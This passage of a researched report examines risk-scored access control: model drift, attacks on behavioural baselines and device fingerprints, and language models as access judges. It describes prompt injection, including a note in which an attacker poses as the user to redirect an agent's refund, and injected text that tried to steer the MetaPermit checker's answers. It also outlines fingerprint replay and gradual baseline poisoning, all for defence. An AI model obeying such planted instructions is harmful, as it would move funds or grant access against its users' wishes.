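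A window shorter than a year also leaves out annual events. On the Czech network, the yearly cycle was stronger than the weekly one at 97 per cent of institutions. A detector with less than a year of data raises an alarm every Christmas unless someone adds an exception, and an accountant's year-end work could cause the same problem for an access score. At one university-like institution, a model with two years of data but no term for the yearly cycle did no better than one with 40 weeks. Adding the term cut the two-year model's error by more than a third.

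Scheduled retraining worked well on this network. After about 2.3 months, the unchanged model's error was more than one and a half times that of a newly trained one, so Koumar and colleagues suggest retraining this type of model every two to three months. However, a traffic forecast can soon be checked against the actual traffic, whereas a risk score depends on labels. In the bank experiment, false alarms increased even though the researchers retrained the model every month. Dropping the oldest data seemed to narrow the gap between the assumed and the true false-alarm rate, but it widened the difference between age groups.

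Retraining can also start when measured performance falls. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system that tests its models every day on events labelled by analysts. The system trains new models if accuracy, averaged over the classes so that rare attacks count as much as normal events, drops below 90 per cent. In the later month of the invented example, this rule would not trigger retraining even though the true average is about 70 per cent, because the average calculated from the enterprise's records is 99 per cent.

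A new version of a model can be worse than the old one. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a design for an intrusion detector that keeps learning, warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns something new. An enterprise should therefore test each new version on a fixed set of confirmed and staged attacks, and keep the previous version in case it needs to revert. According to *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022), there was no known established method for administering models that decide access, including updating them when permissions change.

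### Drift alarms and random reviews

A drift alarm can show when a model needs attention between scheduled updates. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes one for a detector that gives each sample a probability of being normal. The alarm uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of these probabilities differs between old and new samples, then tests whether chance could explain the difference. If chance can't explain it, the method selects a small set of samples that represents the change and updates the model with them.

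Such an alarm responds to change, whether or not the model has become less accurate. In the invented example, the 50 additional missed attacks make up 0.05 per cent of the month's requests, probably too few to affect the distribution noticeably. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* notes more generally that the right boundary between attacks and normal use can move even if the distribution stays the same. False alarms are also likely. Most of the addresses and institutions on the Czech network changed within a year, presumably for harmless reasons in most cases.

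Human review provides more direct evidence, but only about the cases people look at. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) reports on attack detectors that monitored tens of thousands of a company's systems and learned from analysts' verdicts. The detectors' precision generally rose between September 2023 and May 2025, which is good evidence that a deployed model does not have to get worse. But each measurement covers only the 100 most recently investigated tickets, so an attack that raised no alarm could not lower the measured precision.

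To find missed attacks, the enterprise has to review a random sample of allowed requests. In the later month of the example, 60 of 99,460 allowed requests were attacks, or about one in 1,660. A sample of 1,000 would more likely than not contain no attacks. The enterprise would need to review about 5,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one attack, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. It could review more of the requests that scored just below the threshold, where missed attacks may be more common, and weight the results accordingly. It would still need to review some low-scoring requests, because a successful imitator will have a low score.

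Refusals take much less work to check. Of the 540 requests refused that month, 500 were legitimate, so if investigators asked the account owners about a random 100, they would find about 93 mistakes. That would show that most of the attack labels are wrong.

### Adapting to a new job without adapting to an intruder

How quickly should a baseline follow new behaviour? *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* tracks quantities such as logins and downloads with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent days more weight:

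new baseline = (1 − α) × old baseline + α × today's count

Suppose the HR employee's baseline is 25 records, and the system raises an alarm when a day's count exceeds the baseline by more than half. In her new job she opens 60 records a day. If α is 0.1, she triggers an alarm on each of the first six working days, and then the baseline has risen far enough. If α is 0.02, the alarms last for 28 working days. The results are the same for an intruder who uses her account to copy 60 records a day. The faster setting saves her 22 days of alarms, but it also gives investigators 22 fewer days of warning about an intruder. (The next section deals with attackers who shift a baseline on purpose.)

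The system could leave the days that triggered an alarm out of the baseline. That would exclude the intruder's copying, but it would also exclude her new job, so the alarms would continue until someone intervened. Ying and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in choosing which past data a model should keep learning from. The model may learn from an attack unless the system can reliably tell which data are malicious, and a system that could do that would not need a further detection step.

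Their detector separates unusual activity with suspicious characteristics from unusual activity without them, and uses only the latter to refresh its model of harmless behaviour. On public datasets, including simulated attack campaigns, they report 29 to 54 per cent better precision than earlier systems. Precision measures the share of alerts that are correct, so it does not show how often the detector learns to treat an attack as normal.

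*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes a method that stores several patterns of normal behaviour and can deactivate one and revive it later. This would suit the accountant's year-end work, and the method is also meant to keep recurring anomalies from becoming normal. When a new pattern appears, the method decides whether normal behaviour has changed based on how often the pattern occurs over a short period, so an intruder who copies records every day could still pass for an employee with a new job.

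Information from outside the behaviour log can distinguish the two cases. HR knows the employee has changed teams, and her manager can confirm what the new work involves. An enterprise could let the baseline for browser versions update automatically, but require confirmation before accepting a lasting increase in the number of staff records she opens.

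## How do attackers obtain an acceptable score?

An intruder does not have to wait for a baseline to adapt by itself. He can open a few more records each day until mass copying looks normal. The baseline is one of five parts of the decision that attackers can act on:

| Part of the decision | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Acts as the account's owner would |
| Signals | Forges or hides evidence, such as the details of a device |
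| Baseline | Changes the stored record of normal behaviour step by step |
| Model | Finds a combination of values that the model misjudges |
| Challenge | Passes the check that follows a high risk score |

Some of these methods also work in reverse, to make another person look risky and get them locked out.

### Acting like the account's owner

An intruder with the HR employee's password can imitate her without exploiting a software flaw, by working at her usual times and opening no more records than she does. If she opens 25 records a day, copying a database of 5,000 would take 200 working days, but looking up one colleague's salary would take a minute. A behavioural score therefore limits how much an imitator can take, but does little to protect a single valuable file.

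Attackers can also copy physical habits. Some systems continuously verify users by how they move the mouse, and *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes a test of three attacks on such systems. The first generated movements from statistics, the second used a neural network to produce imitations, and the third trained a substitute for the target model and searched for movements that fooled the substitute. All three worked to some degree, and the attack using a substitute model worked better than the statistical one.

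Touch screens have the same weakness. According to *Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015), replaying a victim's recorded strokes fooled earlier systems at a high rate, even if the recording came from a different screen setting. A person's strokes change little over time, which makes them useful for recognition but also keeps old recordings useful to an attacker. The paper's defence picks a screen setting at random for each time interval, so the attacker has to guess which recording will match.

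Language models may help an insider imitate normal social behaviour. *HBEE* (2026) simulates a workplace in which an insider run by a language model adapts to avoid suspicion. The simulated colleagues suspected this insider less often than they suspected a random innocent colleague. Adapting did not detectably change the insider's rank in the behavioural analytics, though that rank may have been high or low. If real colleagues react similarly, a lack of complaints from them is a poor reason to lower a risk score.

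One defence is to model the order of actions as well as their number. Pandey and colleagues have proposed this for EAZTF but have not tested it. An intruder may know when the HR employee works and how much she does, but not the order in which she usually opens records. Ying and colleagues, whose detector follows chains of linked system events, explain that evading such a detector takes careful planning, because the malicious steps must look harmless in the log and still achieve their purpose. They also cite a study in which researchers evaded such a detector by altering system logs automatically.

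Pandey and colleagues also propose stricter requirements for new credentials. A new access key would have to meet them for its first 14 days, however normal its use looked. New employees would therefore face more challenges, whereas the Telenor study relaxed the threshold for new accounts so that their users would face fewer. The stricter requirements also would not help against a stolen key that is more than 14 days old.

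### Copying a device

A browser fingerprint is a set of details that a website reads through a script, such as the browser version, time zone, installed fonts and exact way the browser draws a test image. Some services skip the step-up challenge when they recognise a device by its fingerprint, but any other website the user visits can read the same details. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested what an attacker can do after a fake login page collects a victim's fingerprint and password.

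The researchers used a Mac as the victim's computer and a Windows laptop as the attacker's, and logged in only to their own accounts. They examined 300 popular websites that collected fingerprints and offered a second proof of identity. Only 16 used fingerprints to recognise devices, but these included two of the four banks and four of the eight tax services in the sample. With the copied fingerprint, the Windows laptop passed as the Mac at ten of the 16. Nine of these allowed the login without the second proof, and the tenth did not send its usual email about a login from a new device.

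The attack failed at the other six services because they required an internet address that the victim had used before. Five of the ten vulnerable services also checked the address, but less strictly. Two accepted any address in the victim's city, which an attacker can get through a commercial proxy. Three used whatever address the request stated, so an attacker could enter the victim's.

Criminals had begun to collect the fingerprints this attack requires. Lin and colleagues analysed three collections of phishing sites from 2018 to 2021. Among the sites that imitated one bank, the share that gathered a sufficient fingerprint rose from 1 per cent (1 of 83) to 2 per cent (14 of 685) and then to 22 per cent (74 of 330). Criminal marketplaces also sell stolen passwords with matching fingerprints, for much more than the passwords alone.

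### Why the cost of forgery matters

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, compare what an attacker gains with what the forgery costs:

utility = gain from a successful attack − cost of changing the signals

In their model, an attacker goes ahead only if the utility is high enough. A fake login page can collect a thousand fingerprints for little more than the cost of collecting one. An attacker can get an IP address in the right city by paying for a proxy service, but using the victim's own address may require access to her home or office network. Requiring a familiar address therefore deters more attackers than checking a fingerprint does, even if both are equally good at recognising the legitimate user.

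In the earlier example, the user's usual country had a factor of 0.105 and her usual browser 0.42. A thief who copies both gets a risk score of about 0.04, far below the threshold of 1, because the formula assumes that attackers do not adapt to their victims. If every attacker copied both, this country and browser would be as common in attacks on this user as in her own logins. The correct likelihood ratio would then be 1, which is no evidence either way. Only legitimate users with a new phone or on a trip abroad would still look unusual.

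### Browser data and hardware-backed attestation

Some devices can prove their identity through hardware-backed attestation, which uses a secret key held in a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The access system sends a random number and the chip signs it, often together with a record of the software that ran when the device started.

| | Self-reported browser data | Hardware-backed attestation |
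|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Values that the browser supplies | A signature made with a key that stays in the chip |
| Use of a copy | Works from another device | Fails next time, because the random number is new |
| What a forger needs | Usually one visit by the victim to a fake page | Control of the real device, or a flaw in the chip or in the registration of devices |
| What remains unknown | Whether the values are true | Who or what is controlling the device |

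Lin and colleagues conclude that a fingerprint nobody can forge would need trusted hardware of this kind, unless the service relies on a record of earlier sessions, such as a cookie. Requiring a cookie stops an attacker who has only the password and fingerprint, but not one who has also stolen the cookie. Lin and colleagues did not test attestation, so the case for it here rests on how the cryptography works, not on a measured reduction in attacks. Even with attestation, malware on a registered laptop can send requests with a genuine signature.

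A signal that is hard to forge helps only if it affects the decision. In EAZTF, a missing attestation is one of the warnings in the device signal. That signal and the Isolation Forest together add at most 22 points to the risk score, while a challenge requires 50. An attacker whose other signals all looked normal could therefore fail attestation without being challenged. The enterprise can prevent this by requiring a valid attestation for access instead of only counting it toward the score.

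The gateway should record the internet address it observes, not one that the request claims. *Machine Learning in Access Control* also discusses attribute-hiding attacks, in which the attacker withholds an attribute, such as one that would lead to a refusal. Withholding an attribute gains the attacker nothing if the policy engine takes attributes from the enterprise's own databases and treats a missing value as a reason for caution.

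### Moving the baseline in small steps

In the earlier example, the HR employee's baseline is 25 records a day, and each day's count has a weight of 0.1 in the updated baseline. An intruder who stays just below the alarm level, which is 50 per cent above the baseline, raises the baseline by 5 per cent a day. After 21 working days, he can open 100 records a day without triggering an alarm. With a weight of 0.02, the baseline rises by only 1 per cent a day, and he needs 99 working days.

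*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) measured an attack of this kind on face recognition. Many systems add new images to a user's stored template after a successful match, to account for changes such as a beard or new glasses. The attacker prepares a series of appearances that lead gradually from one the system accepts as the victim to his own face. Each accepted image shifts the template enough for the system to accept the next. Eventually the system admits both people, and its error rates hardly change, so the owner doesn't notice.

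The attack succeeded in more than 70 per cent of cases, with fewer than ten attempts, when the attacker knew the recognition network and the update rules. It succeeded in about 15 per cent when the attacker had to practise on other networks. These rates do not carry over to access logs. An intruder with a stolen account has an easier task in one respect, because opening a few more records requires no disguise.

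The researchers' defence relies on malicious updates consistently pushing the template in one direction. It detected more than 99 per cent of attacks after two malicious images. Ageing and other harmless changes can also push the template in one direction. When the researchers included these, the equal error rate was between 7 and 14 per cent, meaning that at one setting the detector flagged that share of legitimate updates and missed the same share of malicious ones. A new job would cause a similar harmless change in an access log.

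A simpler defence limits the total change. *Your signature is your password* (2020) proposes comparing the current template with the original and asking for further proof if they differ too much. In the HR example, asking for proof once the baseline has doubled would stop the intruder after 15 working days at the faster setting and after 70 at the slower one. *Data Driven Authentication* (2014) suggests learning new behaviour only for a few hours after the user explicitly authenticates, then asking them to authenticate again. Neither measure stops an intruder who can pass these checks.

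A single person has less influence on a model that serves the whole company. Kantchelian and colleagues tested an attacker who repeats a suspicious action so that Google's Facade learns to treat it as normal. Facade tolerated some repetition before its detection got worse. They add that the repetition could itself set off simpler, rule-based alarms. Evidence from other detectors is limited. Ying and colleagues knew of only one comparable system whose developers had tested resistance to corrupted training data in depth, and that test covered only software installation. They acknowledge that their own detector is more sensitive to corrupted data because it replays old activity to avoid forgetting it.

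### Adversarial inputs to the model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model misclassify it. *Machine Learning in Access Control* points out that researchers developed most known attacks for images, where an attacker can alter many pixels by amounts too small to notice. Results from images do not carry over directly to access requests, for several reasons.

The access-control networks of Nobi and colleagues use categories, such as an employee's department, which an attacker cannot change by small amounts as she could the brightness of a pixel. In a real enterprise, administrators also set many of the attributes, so an attacker who wanted to change her department or joining date would first have to break into the system that stores it. The accuracy that Nobi and colleagues measured depends on these values being true.

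The change can also be large. Kireev and colleagues give the example of an attacker who raises a fraudulent payment from $200 to $2,000. Anyone would notice the difference, but the attack still works if the fraud detector accepts the payment, and the attacker earns more.

Kireev and colleagues designed an attack for this kind of data that searches through the permitted changes and, at each step, picks the one that moves the model's output furthest for its cost. For a dataset of about 600,000 card payments, they assumed that a fraudster could change the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three models, the attack caused errors in 45 per cent of the cases originally classified correctly when the changes could cost up to $10. This rose to 57 per cent with a limit of $30 and 68 per cent with no limit.

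Nearly every payment could be altered to fool one neural network, while the success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. But logistic regression was also the least useful model, with an accuracy of only 62 per cent.

In these tests, the attacker could query the model freely and see its score. A policy engine normally reveals only whether it allows, challenges or refuses a request, and it logs every attempt. Access systems may therefore be harder to attack, although an attacker can practise on a substitute model, as in the mouse-movement test.

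An attacker may not need to alter the model's inputs. If a model wrongly grants 5 per cent of forbidden requests, an employee who tries 100 forbidden resources will get into about five. Nobi and colleagues' models wrongly granted a slightly smaller share on most balanced datasets. Limiting the number of refused attempts is a better defence against this than making the model resistant to altered inputs.

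The most thorough defence against altered inputs is to remove every feature that an attacker could change. Kireev and colleagues measured what this costs in accuracy:

| Task | All features | Without forgeable features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting automated Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Detecting card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Predicting repayment of home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

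For the Twitter accounts, the forgeable features added almost nothing to the prediction. In the loan data, applicants could change 28 of the 33 features, which left only five to base a prediction on.

Adversarial training keeps the forgeable features but adds altered examples to the training data, so the model learns to classify them correctly. It worked as long as attackers spent no more than the developers had assumed. A model trained against a budget of $10 still let an attacker with $1,000 make a high profit. Assuming a large budget for every case also made the model less accurate, and for card fraud it eventually did worse than a model without the forgeable features.

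The better version assumed a larger budget where the attacker had more to gain. It gave some protection even against attackers who worked with a fixed budget. With the same assumed budget for every case, training sometimes increased the attacker's profit on the loan data. An enterprise that wanted to apply this to access would have to estimate what each resource is worth to a thief. (If a language model takes part in the decision, attackers can also hide instructions in the text it reads, which the next section covers.)

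### Getting past the challenge

If the risk score is high, the attacker faces a step-up challenge. Device-based challenges, such as a prompt on the user's phone, stop most attackers. Lin and colleagues cite a study of more than 350,000 attempts to take over Google accounts, in which these challenges blocked over 94 per cent of the attempts that began with phishing. In a presentation of their work, they add that the challenges blocked all the automated attempts.

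Many of the remaining attacks could use a fake website that relays the victim's password and code to the real one. A physical security key prevents this. The browser includes the address of the site it is visiting in the data that the key signs, so a signature obtained on a fake site is invalid on the real one. A code from an authenticator app lacks this protection because the victim can enter it on any site, including a fake one. Although only the security key is phishing-resistant, Lin and colleagues recommend both methods over text messages.

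One of the vulnerable shopping services supported authenticator apps, but the copied fingerprint made the login look safe, so the service did not ask for a code. A security key would not have helped, because the service would not have asked for that either. Only eight of the vulnerable services let users require a challenge at every login, and all eight left this option off by default.

A challenge at login also does not stop an attacker who steals the cookie of a session that has already passed it. Lin and colleagues examined one service that initially rejected stolen cookies unless the browser details and IP address also matched. After the service dropped these checks, the researchers could use a stolen cookie from any device. Periodic challenges during a session limit how long a stolen cookie works.

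### Making the victim look risky

Anyone who can influence a victim's signals can also raise the victim's risk score. EAZTF counts failed logins, and its designers assume a lockout after ten failures. If the lockout applies to the account rather than to the source of the attempts, a stranger who knows only the username can keep the owner out by repeatedly failing to log in.

Fewer failures can still cause inconvenience, because they can add as many as 12 points to the score. Normal activity in the simulation has a mean score of 22.3 and a standard deviation of 10.1. If the scores follow a bell curve and usually include no points for failures, an extra 12 points would raise the share of normal requests that reach the challenge threshold from about 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

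A thief who has Alice's password can also get her locked out. In Cloudflare's system, his login from another continent could count as impossible travel and give her account a high score. If the access policy refuses high scores, it shuts out Alice along with the thief. An attacker can also damage the reputation of a shared internet address, which affects everyone who uses it. Corrupting the baseline for a user's account can lock that user out too. Lovisotto and colleagues note that earlier attacks on face recognition replaced the owner's template, locking the owner out. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay undetected, because the victim notices and registers again, but it suits an attacker whose aim is to deny access.

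Counting failures against the device or address they come from is too weak on its own, since a botnet can spread its guesses over thousands of addresses. The enterprise still needs a count for each account, but it can respond to a high count with a challenge instead of a lockout. Apple's Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failed matches, so a stranger who holds the phone up to his own face only delays its owner by a few seconds. For an online account, the challenge can be a security key, which the owner can use but a stranger who knows only her username cannot.

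## Can a language model decide who gets access?

The scores described so far come from numbers and categories, such as a count of records or the name of a browser. A language model can also process text, so it can consider what a document is about, what someone's job involves, or why someone says they need a file. Google wants to use this ability in access decisions. *Beyond Zero*, published in May 2026 by Joseph Valente and Michal Zalewski of Google's parent company, Alphabet, extends BeyondCorp, the Zero Trust design that Google introduced in 2014.

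BeyondCorp decides whether a user may enter an application, while the newer design decides on each action on each resource, so permission to open one file in Google Drive does not carry over to the next. Static policies set a minimum standard, and an AI system called the reasoning engine adds checks when an action is unusual or risky. Valente and Zalewski expect that the engine could eventually also drop a check, such as touching a security key, for users who appear at their usual time and place. An intruder who imitated such a user would also skip the check.

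### Preparing the facts before the request

Running a large model at every click would slow everyone down, so most of the AI's work happens in advance. It turns personnel files, project records, documents and usage logs into stored facts about three things:

- Subjects: a person's job and seniority, or the human who controls an AI agent.
- Data: how confidential a document is and what kind of information it contains.
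- Work: what each subject is currently assigned to, for instance a task that needs the data of customers A, B and C only.

When a request arrives, a fast check compares these facts with the policies. Slower inference examines longer series of actions and can pick out, for example, someone who opens 500 per cent more files than their colleagues. The system can allow, deny or challenge the request. A challenge can require a typed justification, a touch of a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. If suspicion is stronger, the system can "contain" a subject by withdrawing some or all of their access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed them.

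The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an AI agent with permission to read sales reports. An employee gives it a task, and it tries to query a sensitive strategy document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports. The new system would proceed as follows:

1. The stored facts show that the employee works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast. Her risk score is already raised because she has recently tried to open files unrelated to her work.
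2. The document has the label "Highly Confidential", and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it.
3. A policy requires a matching work assignment for data with this label, and she has none.
4. The system issues two challenges. She must confirm that she wanted the agent to open the document, and the team that owns it must approve.
5. Slower inference goes through her recent activity and may find that she has tried to send data out of the company. She does not pass the challenges, so the system contains her.

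A simple rule about work assignments stops SalesGenie. The AI supplies the facts that the rule needs, which would be laborious to keep up to date by hand for every employee and file. The slower inference has more power because it can help cut someone off altogether. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make the vast majority of these containment decisions without a human.

*Beyond Zero* reports no measured rates of false alarms or missed attacks, and no figures for how long a decision takes. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write for Google that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but they give no numbers either. In InfoQ's news report on *Beyond Zero*, Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, calls the paper aspirational and notes that some of its components do not exist yet. Even a low error rate would matter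 a great deal at the thousands of decisions a second that Google has in mind. At 1,000 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 8,600 wrong challenges or refusals a day.

### Nine agents and a formula

Roy and colleagues measured their system, Agentic-ZTA, in October 2026. It guards a simulated military network on which allied nations share data from drones and sensors. One language-model agent acts as the policy engine and consults up to eight others. Three core agents check identity, certificates and known threats, while five supporting agents cover matters such as the condition of the device and the rules for the data. Each agent retrieves the policies that seem relevant, then returns a recommendation, a trust score from 0 to 1 and a confidence level for that score.

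A refusal by any core agent is final. If all the core agents agree to the request, a fixed formula combines the scores:

trust score = sum of (confidence × agent's score) / sum of confidences

In one example, a drone with valid credentials requests write access to the shared data store. Four agents each give it a score of 1, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. The combined trust score is therefore 1, above the threshold of 0.85 for the classified network. If the agent that checks the device had instead given a score of 0 with a confidence of 0.4, the combined score would have been 2.6 / 3.0, or 0.87, and the drone would still have been granted access. A supporting agent that gives a low score with low confidence has little influence, even when the possible fault is serious, and nobody has tested whether the agents' confidence values match their accuracy.

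In another example, a drone presents a copied certificate that is already in use in a second session. According to the paper's description, the certificate agent noticed this. In the recorded results, however, that agent approved the request with a trust score of 1. The overlap between agents still led to the right decision, because the identity agent refused the request.

For the main test, Roy and colleagues generated 160 requests, half of which complied with the policies. They also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules for comparison:

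| | If-then rules | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 160 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Forbidden requests allowed | 0 | 3 |
| Permitted requests refused | 0 | 5 |
| Time for one request | under 1 millisecond | 46 to 134 seconds |

(Two cells of the paper's own table of results appear to have changed places. The counts here follow its text and percentages.)

The agents ran on an ordinary processor, so better hardware would shorten the delay. Their errors are harder to excuse, because the requests differed in listed properties, such as an outdated patch or a failed second proof of identity, that a rule can check perfectly. Roy and colleagues argue that agents are worth having because they could recognise threats that no rule describes, but the test contained no such threats. They also point out that the agents adapt to changes in the policy text without anyone rewriting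 code. This is convenient, though an administrator can also edit a rule.

### Agreement with people

Language models have a clearer advantage when no written rule determines whether to grant access. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied one such case, in which apps ask for permission to use a phone's camera, location or contacts. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people and put the same 111 questions to six models. Depending on the model, the answers matched the majority's on 75 to 86 per cent of the questions.

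In six of the questions, an app requested access it clearly did not need. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. The majority of users refused four, so the models ranged from more careful to less careful than the people they would replace. Six questions are too few for a reliable ranking, and newer models may behave differently.

People also disagree with each other, so the researchers gave two of the models a short statement of each user's preferences. GPT-4o's agreement with individual users rose only from 66 to 70 per cent, and for some users it fell. When users saw GPT-4o's reasons for the decisions that differed from their own, they sided with the model 49 per cent of the time. Its reasons may have included something they had missed, or may simply have been persuasive. Users accepted stricter decisions 60 per cent of the time, but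 more lenient ones only 27 per cent of the time.

A system could leave difficult cases to a human if the model's confidence could be used to identify them. GPT-4o's confidence rose with the share of people who had made the same decision, with a correlation of 0.51. For GPT-4.1, the correlation was practically zero. An enterprise that replaces one model with a newer one would therefore have to check whether its confidence threshold still works.

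### Different answers to the same request

Unlike if-then rules, language models often give different answers to the same input. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that this happened in tests on contract review, even at the setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word. InfoQ's report on *Beyond Zero* quotes a reader who calls using language models for access control "a terrible idea" for that reason.

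In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured the problem for decisions about what an AI agent may do. They gave a model 50 requests, 20 times each. In one version, the model gave the verdict itself. In the other, it answered five multiple-choice questions about the request, such as whether the action is risky and whether it serves the user's goal, and fixed rules turned the answers into a verdict.

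| | Same verdict in all 20 runs | Average share of runs with the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the verdict | 32% | 87% |
| Fixed rules give the verdict | 42% | 90% |

The model gave the same five answers in all 20 runs for only 6 per cent of the requests, which limited how much the fixed rules helped. The rules removed some of this variation, because different sets of answers can lead to the same verdict.

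An attacker can exploit such variation by repeating a refused request. If the model wrongly allows a forbidden request in 13 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 50 per cent chance of being allowed at least once. Storing the refusal and applying it to later attempts would prevent this, but only if the system recognises a reworded request as the same one.

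Speed also limits how often a system can consult a model. *Anchor and Check* (2026) gives a median of 0.69 seconds for one call to a model running on a provider's servers. A person opening one confidential file would hardly notice that delay, but an AI agent performing 100 actions in a row would lose more than a minute if each one required a call. This is a good argument for preparing facts in advance, as Google proposes.

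### One wrong fact, many wrong decisions

A wrong fact recorded during preparation affects every request that depends on it, whereas a wrong verdict affects only one. If the AI classifies the strategy document as an ordinary sales report, the rule about work assignments no longer applies to it. SalesGenie and everyone else who may read sales reports could open it until somebody corrects the label. The log would look normal because each decision would follow the policy.

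The system can also make the opposite error and flag an honest employee. Suppose SalesGenie's user joined the strategy team last week and the project records are out of date. She fails the check because no assignment matches the document, and her risk score is high because the files for her new job look unrelated to her old one. The two warnings seem to confirm each other, but both come from the same outdated record. In Google's design, the verdict also feeds into later risk evaluations, even in other applications, so the error would keep counting against her.

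An enterprise can look for such errors by having people check a sample of the labels, starting with the ones that the most decisions depend on.

### Plausible reasons and hidden instructions

What a requester writes can also sway a language model's decision. Groschupp and colleagues found that some models granted unnecessary access when the justification sounded plausible. For example, a model might grant a booking app access to the user's location on the grounds that the app offers a location-based service. None of the apps in the study was designed to deceive the models.

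Valente and Zalewski suggest asking anyone who emails data to a personal account for a reason, then comparing that reason with the document's contents. This can expose an irrelevant reason, but not a false one from a thief who knows what the document is about. Approval from the document's owner is harder to fake than a convincing reason, which takes almost no effort to write, especially with a language model's help.

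In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. Ma and colleagues give an example in which Alice asks her AI agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While looking through her transactions, the agent finds a note in which Eve, an attacker, poses as Alice and tells it to send the money to Eve. If a second language model has to approve each payment and sees the same note, it may be deceived too.

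In 2020, NIST warned that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages security. If the policy engine contains a language model, an attacker can do this through prompt injection, by putting instructions in text that the model will later process. This requires no stolen password or flaw in the code. Google's design offers several places for such instructions, including the documents that the AI classifies and the justifications that people type. An instruction in a document could be especially harmful if it led to a wrong label, because the label would remain in use. Valente and Zalewski want to limit prompt injection by comparing what an agent is doing with what its user asked for, but they do not discuss attacks on the reasoning engine. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection. Their formula is meant to prevent a single manipulated agent from granting access, but all nine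 agents run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so text that manipulates one may well manipulate others.

MetaPermit provides the best evidence here that a defence can work. Two of its five questions concern only the user's own request, so Eve's note cannot influence the answers. Another asks whether the details of the action, such as the recipient, follow from that request. Eve's account does not, so the rules refuse the payment and tell the agent why. The agent can then pay Bob. Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 simulated attacks on each of two models:

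| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no defence | 26.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 with MetaPermit | 0% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, no defence | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 with MetaPermit | 0.1% | 53.9% |

The researchers inspected the six attacks behind the 0.1 per cent and found that the agent had not carried out any of them. But with the protection in place, Qwen3 completed 19 per cent of open-ended tasks in the code-hosting service GitHub, down from 69 per cent.

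Much of the protection came from having any check at all. In a smaller comparison, the same models gave the verdicts directly, and fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeeded. The main advantage of the fixed rules was that they let the agent do more legitimate work. With Qwen3, it completed 29 per cent of its tasks under the fixed rules and 13 per cent under direct verdicts.

Ma and colleagues also submitted 95 harmful actions directly to MetaPermit, along with text that revealed its rules and told the model which answers to give. The text changed the answer about risk in 17 per cent of cases, but the other answers still blocked every action. With only 95 trials, the attack's true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent.

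*TrustJev* (2026) recommends testing a model in pairs. One test inserts a hidden instruction, which should not affect the decision, and the other changes a fact, which should change the decision if the policy requires it. The second test is needed because a model that ignored all the evidence would pass the first.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to let a model recommend human review, but never to rely on the model alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically. OpenAI sells such models, so this advice runs at least partly against its commercial interest.

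### An AI agent's intent

Another difficulty, as SalesGenie shows, is that the subject requesting access is increasingly a language model itself. Many of the signals in earlier sections mean little for such a subject. It has no typing rhythm or usual working hours, and a rate of requests that would be alarming for a person is normal for software. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare, adds that an agent may exist for only a few minutes, until its task is done. Such an agent has no history of its own, although an enterprise could build a baseline for all runs of the same task.

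The available evidence also includes the user's instructions, the agent's plan and the tools it has used. Valente and Zalewski want to infer from these whether the agent is doing what its user intended. People disagree about whether security should rest on such an inference.

In *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary*, Vigfusson (2026) argues that a system should prove what it can and infer only the rest. By "proven intent" he means cryptographic evidence, tied to a device, that a particular authorised person is behind an action. He co-founded Keystrike, which sells a product that collects such evidence in remote sessions. It verifies that each input came from someone physically using an approved device, and it can block input that lacks this evidence. It does not cover scripts and automated processes in this way, and only early customers can use it to control AI agents' actions.

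Such proof would stop an intruder who has stolen a password and works from his own computer. Vigfusson concedes that it cannot show whether an action is harmless or complies with policy. If SalesGenie's user wanted to steal the strategy document, the proof would correctly identify her as the person behind the request. If she asked for a sales summary and a hidden instruction sent the agent to the document, proof that she started the task would not show that she wanted this file. "Proven intent" is therefore proof of who is responsible for a request, and that person's purpose still has to be inferred or asked about.

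The two positions are similar despite their different terms. Google's design also uses a security key or the user's confirmation when the risk is high, and Vigfusson accepts that both kinds of evidence are necessary. They differ mainly on whether every action should require proof or only the suspicious ones.

### Permissions that can only shrink

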